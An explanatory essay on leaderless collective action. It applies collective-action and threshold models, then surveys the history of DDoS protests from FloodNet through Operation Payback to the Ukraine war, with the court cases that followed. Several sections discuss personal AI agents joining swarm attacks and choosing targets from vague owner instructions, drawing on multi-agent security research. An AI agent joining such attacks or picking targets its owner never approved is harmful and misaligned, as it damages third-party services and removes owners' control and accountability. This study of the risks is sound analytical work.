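# Leaderless collective action through personal AI agents, and who answers for it

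## Leaderless action, personal agents and the three questions of attribution

Leaderless collective action is action by many people towards a shared aim when no one has the authority to direct them. Examples include a consumer boycott that spreads by word of mouth and a street protest that grows out of a social media post. The participants may admire or imitate somebody, but nobody can order them to start or stop. Since the late 1990s people have also acted this way through their computers. This includes ordinary politics, such as thousands of people sending comments to a public agency, and hacktivism, which means breaking into, blocking or disrupting computer systems for a political aim. Anonymous, a loose network, became the best-known name in hacktivism.

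A personal AI agent is software built on a language model that acts online for one person, using that person's accounts or computer. Its owner is the person or company that runs it and for whom it acts. Its developer is the company or project that makes the model or the agent software. Such agents book travel, manage calendars and negotiate purchases, and they post messages to each other on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in 2026. An agent that can read its owner's email can also read a call to action and respond to it. When many owners' agents respond to the same call, some of those owners may have done nothing more than give a general instruction the day before. How much this changes collective action depends on what made it hard before.

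### Why a shared interest is not enough

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Olson (1965) argued that members of a large group will not necessarily work together for a shared aim, even when they all agree on the aim and the method. Every member benefits from success whether or not they helped, while helping is a burden and barely affects the result. A self-interested person therefore leaves the work to others, which economists call free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of air pollution, where one person's restraint makes too little difference for anyone to notice, so governments compel it by law.

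Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign's success would be worth €50 to each of 10,000 supporters, and that an hour's work by any one of them costs that person €10 and raises the chance of success by one in ten thousand. That person's expected benefit from the hour is half a cent. If an agent could do the same work for a tenth of a cent, the expected benefit would exceed the cost.

Olson thought large groups could get their members to contribute either by coercing them or by offering a separate reward that goes only to those who contribute. Members of small groups may act voluntarily, though they usually contribute less than would be best for the group. Olson wrote mainly about economic organisations such as unions and cartels, and conceded that his argument was not particularly useful for studying religious or philanthropic groups. Conviction gives a person a reason to join a protest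 whether or not their presence affects the outcome, but they may still stay at home if going is dangerous or takes all day.

### The threshold model

The danger of taking part often depends on how many others do. Police can easily arrest one person who breaks a curfew, but not ten thousand. The sociologist Granovetter built a model on this fact in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's participation threshold is the number of others who must already be acting before that person joins in. At that point, the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived costs.

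Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each, where a threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be second, so no one else joins. Newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

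The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that is acting after t rounds, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Everyone whose threshold the present turnout meets will act in the next round, so

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

and growth stops where F(r) = r. The average threshold is a poor guide to where that point lies. Granovetter took 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around 25 and gradually widened the curve. Final turnout crept up to about six. When the standard deviation, a measure of spread, passed roughly 12.2, turnout leapt to nearly 100, though the average person was no more willing than before.

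Chance has a similar effect. Suppose every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common in a city, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37 per cent of these crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. Just over half of the crowds therefore have at most one rioter.

People do not follow thresholds this strictly. When Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a small amount of randomness to individual behaviour, the collective outcome became less sensitive to small changes in the crowd. For example, the riot that stopped because nobody had threshold 1 can continue if a person with threshold 2 sometimes joins after seeing only one other person.

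### What organisers do, and what can replace them

In a march, a boycott or a letter-writing campaign, organisers close such gaps deliberately. They choose a target, recruit people, set a time, supply tools and keep people going when enthusiasm fades. Something that gives no orders can do parts of each of these jobs.

| Job | Shared document | Software tool | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Holds proposals; people decide | Carries a target that somebody entered | Can pick one from a general instruction |
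| Recruit | Spreads as readers pass it on | Makes joining easier for the unskilled | Can write to people and to other agents |
| Set a time | Lists a date | Can start many participants together | Can watch for a signal and act on it |
| Supply tools | Offers templates and guidance | Is the tool | Can adapt what its owner already has |
| Keep people going | Shows progress | Sends reminders, keeps a count | Continues while its owner does something else |

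Agents differ most from the older aids in who chooses the target. When people use a document or a conventional tool, some person has named the target. An owner who tells an agent to "help the campaign" may never learn whom the agent chose.

Movements have gone without organisers for quite different reasons. "Leaderless resistance", a term that the American white supremacist Louis Beam popularised in the 1980s and 1990s, describes individuals and very small cells who share an ideology and act without orders from a centre. In 2012 the political scientists Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg proposed the term "connective action" for open and mostly lawful protests, such as Occupy Wall Street and those of Spain's *indignados* in 2011, in which people took up a broad slogan and spread it through social media with their own stories attached. They argued that people find such sharing rewarding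 in itself, so free riding matters less, and that digital networks can do much of what a formal organisation does.

Such groups may still have leaders. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Freeman (1972) drew on experience of the American women's liberation movement, where many groups rejected structure on principle. Freeman argued that any group that stays together for long acquires a structure, and that banning formal structure leaves only the informal kind. Friends who talk between meetings settle questions before the other members hear of them. These friends become what Freeman called an elite, a small group with power over a larger one and usually no direct responsibility to it. Because the members never gave the elite its power, they have no means of taking it back. Journalists also want a spokesperson, and if the movement does not choose one, they pick someone whom the movement cannot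 dismiss.

*The Tyranny of Tyranny (1974)*, Cathy Levine's reply in the journal Black Rose, defended leaderless groups and accused Freeman of distorting and maligning them. The two views partly overlap, since Freeman accepted that an unstructured group occasionally works well. Such a group needs a narrow task, a small number of similar members, constant communication, and more than one person able to do each job. The need for communication usually limits it to about five people, or to 10 or 15 if it consists of overlapping subgroups.

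Agents relax several of these limits. A group of five contains 10 pairs of people who must keep in touch, but a group of a thousand contains 499,500, which no group of humans can manage. A thousand agents can easily all read one page instead. Agents that run on the same model are also similar and largely interchangeable. But informal power remains, because whoever writes that page or chooses the default settings of the agents' software can steer participants who never chose that person and may not know who it is.

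### Agents in the crowd of 100

An agent reduces the time and skill its owner needs to join in, and the owner may also feel less exposed. If joining is easier or feels safer, thresholds fall. Take the crowd that stalled, with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, and suppose that agents lower everybody's threshold by one. The two people at 2 move to 1 and join as soon as the window breaks. Three people are then acting, which is more than the next person requires, and all 100 join. But the reduction has to reach those two people. If it reached only the others, the window-breaker would still be alone.

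An agent's refusal can stop a collective action when each person joins only if everyone before them has, but it has little effect once joining has become easier for everybody. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, if the agent of the person with threshold 1 declines to take part, the 98 people with higher thresholds never join. If agents have first lowered every threshold by one, a single refusal removes one participant and the other 99 go ahead.

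Speed alone does not change how many people eventually join. The whole crowd joins after 100 rounds, which take an hour and forty minutes at a minute per round but only a minute and forty seconds at a second per round. Faster rounds give a site's staff less time to respond, and participants less time to reconsider or to learn that the call rested on a false report. Faster reactions do raise turnout if people leave while they wait, which Granovetter's simple version does not include.

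That version also assumes that everyone can see everyone else. This is rarely true in real riots. Granovetter cites a study of the 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles that counted more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days. Agents that all watch the same feed come much closer to seeing everyone. They may also make similar judgments, especially if they share a model. If a hundred agents each had a threshold of 25, none would act until 25 outsiders had acted, and then all of them would act in the same round.

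### Swarms and swarm attacks

A swarm is a large number of agents whose actions add up to a joint effect, whether or not anyone directs them. A swarm attack works because many agents take part, each of which could do little alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines send a site so much traffic that ordinary visitors cannot use it. It also cites "brigading", in which groups of people or bots vote down or obstruct other users' posts, and cases where participants with limited access each gather a piece of information and the pieces together reveal something confidential. The paper suggests that AI agents would also be able to adapt during an attack and look for new weaknesses together. It puts attacks whose strength comes from combining different abilities, rather than from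 numbers, in a separate category.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes swarm attacks in similar terms but adds that the same effects can occur without hostile intent. One agent may direct others towards a legitimate but badly specified goal and unintentionally overload a service. It is therefore hard to tell an attack from an accident by its effects. A lawful campaign that draws more participants than a website can handle presents the same difficulty.

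Both papers are largely forecasts. Hammond and colleagues rely on precedents involving fairly simple bots and human crowds. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say they aim to describe threats before these become common, and they justify this by arguing that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Hammond and colleagues noted in early 2025 that, to their knowledge, developers ran security tests only on individual systems. Such tests would miss a harm that appears only when thousands of agents make the same harmless-looking request.

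### Which machine, which person, and who answers

After such an event, attribution means establishing which machine or agent acted, which person or body stood behind it, and who must answer for it. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates these questions with an invented case. An intruder attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, aged 84, but George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, has taken control of it from Greece. The head of the group, Sergey, recently had dinner with Ivan, a friend in the Russian security service. Ivan mentioned a problem with some activity at a facility in San Francisco but never spoke of hacking.

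Karen's computer is part of the answer to "which machine", and George is the answer to "which person". Technical records cannot settle whether Sergey, Ivan or the Russian state bears responsibility, because that is partly a matter of law and policy. Which answer someone needs depends on what they will use it for. A technician who wants to stop the traffic needs to find the machine, a prosecutor needs to identify George, and a foreign ministry needs to know whether to blame a government. Lin points out that even the step from machine to person is uncertain. An internet address may lead to a provider that no longer has the relevant records, and a subscriber's name does not show who was using the computer.

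*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) treats attribution as a matter of degree, rather than a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Investigators reduce uncertainty on three levels. Technical work establishes how an incident happened. Operational analysis establishes what kind of attack it was and what kind of attacker carried it out. Strategic judgement addresses who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical level to the strategic one, because files and logs can show how an intruder got in but seldom show a motive. Other sources help, such as intercepted messages or a photograph that ties an online name to a building. There are more incidents than people to examine them, so how far investigators go depends heavily on the damage.

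Personal agents complicate each step. Suppose a thousand agents overload a town council's website after reading the same post. The logs may lead only to the owners' accounts because, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues observe, most current deployments let agents use credentials that belong to a human or to an existing service. Investigators then can't tell from the records what the agent did and what the person did, and if one agent passed the task to another, they may not be able to tell which agent acted. Finding the owner also reveals less than finding George did. One owner may have ordered the action, another may have asked only for "support", and a third may have known nothing about it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend recording whether the intent came from a human's instruction, the system's own learned behaviour or a mixture, because the damage can look the same in every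 case while the remedy differs.

Deciding who must answer is harder still. Rid and Buchanan say the ultimate goal of attribution is to identify an organisation or a government, but in the council's case there may be neither. Its investigators could identify all thousand owners, the author of the post and the developer of the software, and still face the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a result to which many contributed a little. They may not identify all these people, because each owner's share of the damage is too small to justify an investigation. Owners who expect this will see less risk in joining, and their thresholds will fall.

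## Virtual sit-ins and Operation Payback: protest with lent computers, 1998 to 2013

From 1998, several protest groups asked their supporters to lend a computer instead of turning up in person. A supporter opened a web page or installed a program, and the computer repeatedly sent requests to a website. One computer made no noticeable difference, but thousands could slow the site down or take it offline. Nobody could order supporters to join, but somebody usually chose the target and the time, so the campaigns were only partly leaderless. Courts in Germany, Britain and the United States later had to decide how to treat one person's contribution, and the outcomes ranged from an acquittal to an order to pay $183,000.

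### FloodNet and the Zapatistas, 1998

The Zapatistas are a rebel group in Chiapas, Mexico, that supports Indigenous rights. Early in 1998, sympathisers abroad called on people to protest by reloading the websites of five financial institutions in Mexico City by hand, repeatedly and at the same time. Four artists and activists, Ricardo Dominguez, Carmin Karasic, Brett Stalbaum and Stefan Wray, then automated the reloading with software called FloodNet. According to The Thing's *The Electronic Disturbance Theater*, a history of the group they formed, they first used it on 10 April 1998 against the website of Mexico's president, Ernesto Zedillo. Participants now only had to leave a page open, which Rhizome's *Tactical Poetics* notes let a protest run for 24 hours instead of one.

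The organisers chose three websites as targets for an action on 9 September. According to their call, which Rhizome's *Chronology of SWARM* reproduces, Zedillo's site represented government, the Pentagon's the military and the Frankfurt Stock Exchange's finance. Route Fifty's *DOD bites back at hackers preying on its Web servers* (1998) reports that the group also objected to the Pentagon because the Defense Department funded the School of the Americas, which trained Latin American soldiers.

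Participants had little to decide beyond whether to join. They could type a short message, which the target's server stored in its error log, where hardly anyone except the site's administrator would see it. For example, if someone requested a page called "human_rights", the server logged that human rights were "not found on this server".

*The Coming Swarm* (Sauter, 2014), a history and defence of these protests, puts the largest turnout at 18,000 and finds that FloodNet rarely took a site down. The group behind FloodNet could have multiplied the traffic by technical means but refused, because it wanted the volume to reflect the number of people taking part. Some hackers thought this made the software badly designed.

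The group did not try to hide anyone's identity. The four organisers used their own names and warned participants on their website that the government would collect their internet addresses, which they compared to being photographed at a street protest. Participants who read the warning knew roughly what might happen to them if they joined.

Governments responded with software of their own. On 10 June 1998, according to the artists' statement in the ISEA Archives, a collection on electronic art, the Mexican government introduced a countermeasure that crashed any browser running FloodNet. The Pentagon did something similar in September, having had time to prepare because the organisers had announced the action in advance. According to Pentagon sources cited in The Thing's *Cyber-civil disobedience*, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, directed the response.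 The Pentagon redirected incoming requests to a small program that rapidly displayed a series of coffee cups across the bottom of the participant's browser and, according to Dominguez, crashed the browser.

The Pentagon hit back at the machines sending requests without needing to know who the protesters were, and some of those machines belonged to American civilians. Critics asked at the time whether the armed forces should be doing this at all, even in defence. The courts said little about the matter, partly because arrests for such protests were rare in the United States until Anonymous adopted the tactic a decade later.

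### The online demonstration against Lufthansa, 2001

In May 1999 the asylum seeker Aamir Ageeb died on a Lufthansa flight to Sudan while the German authorities were deporting him. Jekutsch (2008), in *Lufthansa goes offline*, recalls that Ageeb was bound and wearing a helmet when he suffocated. His death made many Germans aware that deportations took place on ordinary scheduled flights. Airlines earned money from these deportations, usually by selling three last-minute seats, one for the deportee and two for the police escort.

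Two German groups, Kein Mensch ist illegal ("no one is illegal") and Libertad!, decided to extend the protests to the internet by targeting Lufthansa's website on 20 June 2001, the day of the airline's shareholder meeting in Cologne. According to the later indictment, cited in LabourNet's *Eine Ansammlung elektronischer Signale*, 250 groups and about 13,000 individuals took part. The participants used an adapted version of FloodNet, and the site was unavailable for part of the time.

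The organisers had published their reasoning months earlier, and prosecutors later used it as evidence. *Online Demo Urteil*, the 2005 judgment of the Frankfurt local court, quotes their first call, from March 2001. Lufthansa wanted its customers to book online instead of at a travel agency, and the organisers predicted that a blocked homepage would not help those customers trust the internet. They also promised software that would let people with no computer skills take part with a click.

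The state prosecuted an organiser, Andreas-Thomas Vogel, who had published the appeal on Libertad's website. Police searched the group's offices and seized its computers. In July 2005 the local court fined him €900 for publicly inciting others to commit a crime, as Forum Recht's *Online-Demo doch nicht strafbar* reports. To convict him, the court had to find that the demonstration was a crime. It found that it was coercion, which in German law means using force, or threatening appreciable harm, to make someone do or put up with something. The court held that the participants had used force against both Lufthansa and the internet users they kept off the site. It treated the airline's financial losses as the appreciable harm.

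The Frankfurt Higher Regional Court reversed this on 22 May 2006. EDRi's *Frankfurt Appellate Court says online demonstration is not coercion* reports that the court found neither violence nor coercion, because the demonstration aimed to influence public opinion. Sauter likewise reads the ruling as finding that the participants had not used force to compel Lufthansa to act. Because the demonstration was not a crime, Vogel had not incited one.

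Persuading the public and putting pressure on a company are harder to separate than this suggests. The organisers hoped for public attention, but they also expected the airline to lose its customers' confidence, and Sauter lists disrupting ticket sales among their stated goals. The German parliament widened the offence of computer sabotage in 2007, so the ruling does not settle how a court would treat the same action today.

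German courts have another approach to the question, which they developed for street blockades. In a 2011 decision on a protester's conviction for a physical sit-in, reproduced by the criminal-law journal HRRS, the Federal Constitutional Court held that judges must consider how closely the location and the people obstructed relate to the subject of the protest. Where the connection is close, those people may have to tolerate more inconvenience. The Lufthansa demonstration might do fairly well on this test, since the website sold seats on the same scheduled flights that carried deportees. A blockade of an unrelated company's site, chosen because it was easy to disrupt, would do badly.

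### Operation Payback, 2010

Anonymous had no membership list, and anybody could speak in its name. In September 2010 a subgroup called AnonOps began attacking the websites of film and music industry associations, in a campaign it named Operation Payback. Thousands of people took part, acting on AnonOps's belief that the associations had hired an Indian firm, Aiplex, to attack the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay. Aiplex's managing director had told a newspaper that film companies often hired the firm to stop piracy, but Sauter found it far from clear that these associations had ever hired it to attack the site.

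On 28 November WikiLeaks began publishing leaked American diplomatic cables. Within days PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and the Swiss bank PostFinance stopped handling donations to it. AnonOps retaliated against these companies and others, attacking more than ten websites between 6 and 10 December, including those of the Swedish prosecution authority and the US senator Joseph Lieberman. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, noted that a hacker called Jester had already mounted a denial-of-service attack on WikiLeaks itself.

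The volunteers ran a free program called the Low Orbit Ion Cannon. They could enter a target themselves or choose the "hive mind" setting, which handed control to whoever ran a particular chat channel. A volunteer could then go to work or to bed while the computer joined attacks on targets chosen later. FloodNet participants had seen the list of targets before they joined, whereas volunteers who used hive mind had agreed to a cause and a group of strangers. An owner who tells an AI agent to "help the campaign" consents to even less. A group of Israeli students had released a similar tool in 2008, two years before Operation Payback, and a state-backed version later appeared in the war over Ukraine.

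Downloads of one popular version of the program rose from 5,318 in August 2010 to 116,988 in December, including 58,795 during the five days of attacks. Participants later claimed that attendance in the campaign's chat channels rose from about 70 to more than 7,000. The download figures do not show how many people took part, because some downloaders were probably only curious and some participants used other versions.

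They also do not show who took the sites down. AnonOps had help from several large botnets, which are networks of computers controlled without their owners' knowledge. Sauter concluded that these hijacked machines contributed substantially to the downtime but gave no figure for their share. MTLR's *Hacktivists Crowd-Source DDoS Attacks, Luring Thousands into Felonies* (2010), a law review's blog post from the month of the attacks, likewise described the volunteers as adding to a capacity that Anonymous already had. The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman believes that one person with a botnet carried out the campaign's first strike, against Aiplex. Many volunteers may therefore have added very little, and some of the sites might have gone down without them.

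This did not make the volunteers any harder to find. In December 2010 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands found that the program did nothing to protect its users' internet addresses (Prince, 2010, *WikiLeaks Supporters Behind Operation Payback Traceable, Researchers Report*). Every request carried the sender's address, and an internet provider could match that address to a subscriber. Many volunteers did not know this. One guide for beginners put the chance of arrest at "next to zero", and a technology website told readers that a server under attack would usually keep no records. But PayPal kept extensive logs, and the FBI worked from a list of addresses the company had compiled.

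The guide was partly right about the odds. American prosecutors charged 14 people over the PayPal attack, or about one for every 4,200 downloads of that version during those five days. But each defendant faced two felony counts, with a maximum of 15 years in prison and a $500,000 fine.

Much of the threat came from how American sentencing guidelines treat a shared loss. The guidelines assign points to an offence and convert the total into a recommended term. PayPal put its losses at about $5.5 million. Sauter calculated that a court that accepted this figure and counted at least 250 victims would reach 31 points, enough for a first offender to receive up to 135 months. The loss accounted for 18 of those points. The full loss from the attack, including the part caused by hijacked machines, would have counted against each defendant.

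No court tested this calculation. In December 2013, 13 of the 14 made a deal, while the last was ineligible because of charges in another case. Eleven pleaded guilty to a felony and a misdemeanour. If they stayed out of trouble for a year, the government would let them withdraw the felony plea and would recommend probation, according to The Daily Beast's *Inside the ‘PayPal 14’ Trial*. The other two admitted only the misdemeanour and would probably spend 90 days in prison, according to HuffPost (2013). Each defendant agreed to pay $5,600. IBTimes UK put the total at almost $80,000, less than 1.5 per cent of what PayPal said it had lost. Stanley Cohen, a defence lawyer, called the outcome a "big win for civil disobedience". Pierre Omidyar, the chairman of PayPal's parent company eBay, had asked prosecutors for leniency, pointing out that PayPal had recorded thousands of computers attacking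 its servers.

A British court sentenced Christopher Weatherhead to 18 months in prison for his role in Operation Payback, although he had not taken part in the attacks. His sentence was much heavier than those of the Americans who had lent their computers. German and British prosecutors each singled out a person who had helped a crowd to act, but only the British prosecution succeeded.

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed in 2014 that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had itself mounted a denial-of-service attack on chat servers that Anonymous used. By some estimates the attack lasted more than 30 hours. Coleman objected that it cut off thousands of people, many of whom had nothing to do with Operation Payback.

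### Eric Rosol's minute

In February 2011 the governor of Wisconsin was trying to strip public employees of most of their bargaining rights. Anonymous responded by attacking Koch Industries, a large private company whose owners were prominent backers of conservative causes. According to the indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Man Charged With Taking Part In Cyber-Attack On Koch Industries*, Anonymous advertised the attack and looked for participants in chat channels. It allegedly named one of the company's consumer websites as the target on 27 February and the corporate site, Kochind.com, the next day.

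Eric Rosol, a truck driver from Black Creek, Wisconsin, joined the attack on Koch Industries' website on its second day. He ran the Low Orbit Ion Cannon for about one minute, and the site was offline for about 15 minutes. Prosecutors first charged him with two felonies, each carrying up to five years in prison, but he eventually pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour. On 2 December 2013 a federal judge sentenced him to two years' probation and ordered him to pay $183,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Man Sentenced For Anonymous Attack On Koch Industries*.

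The $183,000 Rosol had to pay was what Koch Industries had paid a consulting group to protect its websites. When he pleaded guilty, he and the prosecution agreed that the direct loss from the attack was less than $5,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He therefore had to pay at least 36 times the direct loss, for an attack in which he was one of an unknown number of participants.

Whether Rosol caused the expense depends partly on when Koch hired the consultants. Koch argued that it hired them when it learned of the planned attack, according to the Wichita radio station KMUW (2013). If so, Rosol's minute in the attack cannot have caused the expense, because Koch was reacting to a threat from the whole group, perhaps before Rosol had decided to join. Sauter describes the consultants' work as a result of the attack, intended to improve the company's systems. That would link the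 expense a little more closely to Rosol, but much of the money would then have paid for protection against future attacks.

Sauter attributes the size of the order to joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover an entire loss from any one of the people who caused it. The prosecutors' announcements give the amount but not the legal basis. Whatever the basis, the result is hard to reconcile with the PayPal case, which ended the same week. The PayPal defendants had joined a far more damaging attack, yet each paid about a thirty-third of what Rosol had to pay. The difference seems to have depended more on what each company claimed and what each lawyer could negotiate than on what anyone's computer did.

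Unlike Rosol, two men who had joined an earlier Anonymous campaign against the Church of Scientology went to prison. Dmitriy Guzner was sentenced to 366 days and ordered to pay $37,500, and Brian Mettenbrink was sentenced to a year and ordered to pay $20,000.

### Were these sit-ins?

The Electronic Disturbance Theater called its actions "virtual sit-ins", after the American civil rights protests in which Black students sat at lunch counters that refused to serve them. If the comparison is fair, Rosol's punishment looks absurd. Sauter points out that sit-ins in the United States typically lead to a trespass charge at most, which in Massachusetts carries a maximum penalty of a $100 fine and 30 days in jail.

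Sauter's defence of the comparison starts from the lack of public space online. People who object to a company can stand on the pavement outside its headquarters, where staff and customers have to walk past them. Online, every site belongs to somebody, and a protester who sets up a separate page can expect almost nobody to read it. Any online protest that its target cannot ignore will therefore interfere with someone's property.

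Sauter then draws on the philosopher David Lefkowitz, who argues that the right to take part in politics includes a right to civil disobedience, even in a mistaken cause, and that other people should bear some of the burden. On this view the state may impose a penalty, such as a token fine or a brief detention, but not a punishment severe enough to condemn the act and deter others. A year in prison is clearly too severe by this standard, and so is a debt of $183,000 for a truck driver.

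Sauter concedes that the comparison has a weakness, which is that the public may not notice an online protest. Customers at a lunch counter sit-in could see the protesters and work out what they wanted. A visitor to a blocked website sees a page that fails to load, and may well blame the company's technicians.

Some of the strongest objections came from other hackers. Oxblood Ruffin belonged to the Cult of the Dead Cow, a group that wrote software to help people get around state censorship. People who did this work saw blocking a website as the same tactic that censors used. In 2000 Ruffin compared denial-of-service protests to "shouting down one's opponent" and called them "illegal, unethical, and uncivil", whatever their cause.

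Sauter's answer depends on how much the owner relies on the website. Lufthansa kept flying while its homepage was down, and it could still put its case to the press. But in 1997, a campaign in Spain tried to make a small internet provider, the Institute for Global Communications, drop a Basque publication, the *Euskal Herria Journal*. The attack cut off the websites and email of more than 13,000 subscribers, and the provider removed the journal under protest. Sauter accepts that this was censorship. The campaign was also popular, and the newspaper El País supported it for a time, so an action can have a large and sincere crowd behind it and still not resemble a sit-in.

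The distinction is useful, but somebody has to apply it before the attack starts, and participants may know very little about the target. Ethan Zuckerman, who studied these attacks and wrote the foreword to Sauter's book, originally opposed them outright because governments used them to silence critics and could easily deny doing so. Sauter persuaded him to see the protests differently, though he still calls the tactic "problematic".

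Another objection is that the participants risked too little. Ruffin argued in 2013 that civil disobedience means breaking the law openly, accepting arrest and arguing one's case in court. The writer Evgeny Morozov dismissed internet activism as ideal for "a lazy generation". FloodNet comes closer to Ruffin's standard than Operation Payback does, since its organisers gave their names and warned everyone else. Most of the PayPal volunteers seem to have expected to stay anonymous, and those who ended up in court had not intended to. Sauter replies that a protest open only to people who can risk a criminal record excludes nearly everybody, and that democracies already value anonymity in the secret ballot. This is a reasonable case for anonymous protest, but it weakens the comparison with the lunch-counter sit-ins, where the protesters showed their faces.

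The computer scientist Dorothy Denning took a narrower position. Some newspapers had been calling such groups cyberterrorists, but Denning told a congressional panel in May 2000 that most activists were not terrorists, whether they joined a march or a web sit-in. Denning knew of no attack that had led to violence or injury, although some might have intimidated their victims, and said that where to draw the line was "a judgment call". Denning also noted that the Electronic Disturbance Theater and a British group, the electrohippies, regarded their own actions as civil disobedience. This testimony gives the sit-in argument only limited support, because an act can be wrong or illegal without being terrorism.

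The electrohippies, who organised a similar action against the World Trade Organization in 1999, argued that their method was legitimate because it only worked if a great many people joined. They called this a "guarantee of democratic accountability". An unpopular cause would fail to slow the site. The argument is good as long as each person supplies one computer's worth of traffic, as with FloodNet. With botnets, a site can go down whether or not many people want it to, and the owners of the hijacked machines have not agreed to take part. Sauter considers using such machines grossly unethical for that reason.

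The hive mind setting falls in between, because the volunteers agreed to take part but not necessarily to each target. Sauter argues that organisers who accept control of other people's computers take on a duty to keep in touch with the volunteers, get their consent before changing the campaign significantly, and tell them how to withdraw.

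## Volunteer attack software in the war over Ukraine

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Ukrainian minister of digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced on social media that Ukraine was creating an "IT army". Volunteers could join by following a Telegram channel. The army's first task was to attack 31 websites of Russian banks, businesses and government bodies. A pro-Russian group called NoName057(16) recruited volunteers to install DDoSia, a program that used their computers for denial-of-service attacks on countries that supported Ukraine.

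As in Operation Payback, the volunteers lent their computers and other people chose the targets. But these volunteers were taking sides in a war, and there is evidence that a government was behind each campaign.

### Size and pay

News reports that put the IT Army at about 300,000 people were counting subscribers to its Telegram channel. According to *The IT Army of Ukraine* (Soesanto 2022), that count peaked at 307,165 on 26 March 2022 and had fallen to 259,225 by 10 June. Many subscribers may never have attacked anything; Soesanto, for example, joined hundreds of such channels and chats only to read them. The IT Army's discussion group, where volunteers helped each other with technical problems, had only about 3,200 members. Russia's foreign ministry, which is not a neutral source, said that more than 65,000 "sofa hackers" regularly took part in attacks on Russia. Soesanto concluded that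 nobody, including the IT Army itself, knew the real number.

NoName was much smaller. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, estimated that the group had mobilised some 4,000 users, according to ABC News (2025). The US Justice Department says NoName published a daily ranking of the volunteers who had launched the most attacks and paid those at the top in cryptocurrency. Payment is the kind of separate reward that Olson thought large groups need. Fedorov's call promised "tasks for everyone" and did not mention money.

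Volunteers may not have supplied all the attack traffic. In May 2022 the IT Army's website listed a commercial attack-for-hire service as its only partner, and later that month American authorities seized the service's internet domain. US prosecutors allege that Russian military intelligence paid for another group, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn, to use services of this kind. A state that buys traffic and lets volunteers take the credit is close to running a false crowd, in which one organiser poses as many independent people.

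### Who picked the targets

An official at Fedorov's ministry said in March 2022 that "channel curators" set all the IT Army's tasks. Other groups copied these tasks. On 18 March the IT Army's channel named a newspaper published by a Chechen government ministry as a target. The details appeared in another group's chat three minutes later and in five more channels and chats within about four hours, and some of the posts did not name the source. An outsider watching the attacks could easily have thought that several groups had chosen the same newspaper independently.

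Volunteers sometimes suggested targets to the curators. In April one member of the chat proposed attacking the state system that certifies and taxes every bottle of alcohol produced in Russia, and raised the idea three times. The channel adopted it on 2 May and credited a subscriber. Volunteers also argued for weeks about a Russian payment company. One objected that people needed at least one way to send money from Russia to Ukraine. Others attacked the company without waiting for the IT Army, which made it a priority on 29 March. The volunteers could therefore influence the curators, but they had not chosen them and had no vote.

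NoName's leaders chose its victims, according to the Justice Department. CSIS's *How a Cyber Alliance Took Down Russian Cybercrime* reports that the victims included Swedish authorities and banks, more than 250 German companies and institutions, and organisations linked to the June 2025 NATO summit.

The IT Army posted its targets openly on most days, in Ukrainian and English, so volunteers could check them, but some tools let them skip this step. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) lists one that fetched the day's targets automatically and another that let people hand over rented computing power for later attacks. Volunteers who used these tools agreed to a cause without approving each target, much like those who chose "hive mind" in 2010. NoName's volunteers knew which side they were on and what they might earn, but probably knew less about who ran the group, which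 the Justice Department describes as a "covert project".

### Effects and fading interest

Vu and colleagues measured attacks from two months before the invasion to four months after it. Their decoy computers around the world recorded 1.7 million denial-of-service attacks across all countries. Attacks on Russia jumped on 2 March and peaked four days later at 1,137 victims in a day. Attacks on Ukraine rose later and peaked at 1,296 victims on 31 March. In both countries the surge lasted only a few weeks.

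The decoys record only attacks that bounce traffic off other people's machines, so they miss anything sent straight from a volunteer's computer, and they cannot identify the attacker. But the IT Army's Telegram channel shows a similar decline. Its announcements peaked at 40 on 27 February and fell below 10 a day within two weeks. The curators promoted more targets in May and June than before, yet subscribers replied and reacted far less. By early 2023 the channel had about 200,000 subscribers.

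Soesanto offers three likely reasons for the loss of subscribers: the novelty wore off, the tasks were repetitive, and the attacks had little effect on the fighting. In Granovetter's simple model, nobody who joins ever leaves, but these volunteers drifted away while many others remained. NoName's daily ranking and payments gave its volunteers a new reason to continue each day, which may have helped it last.

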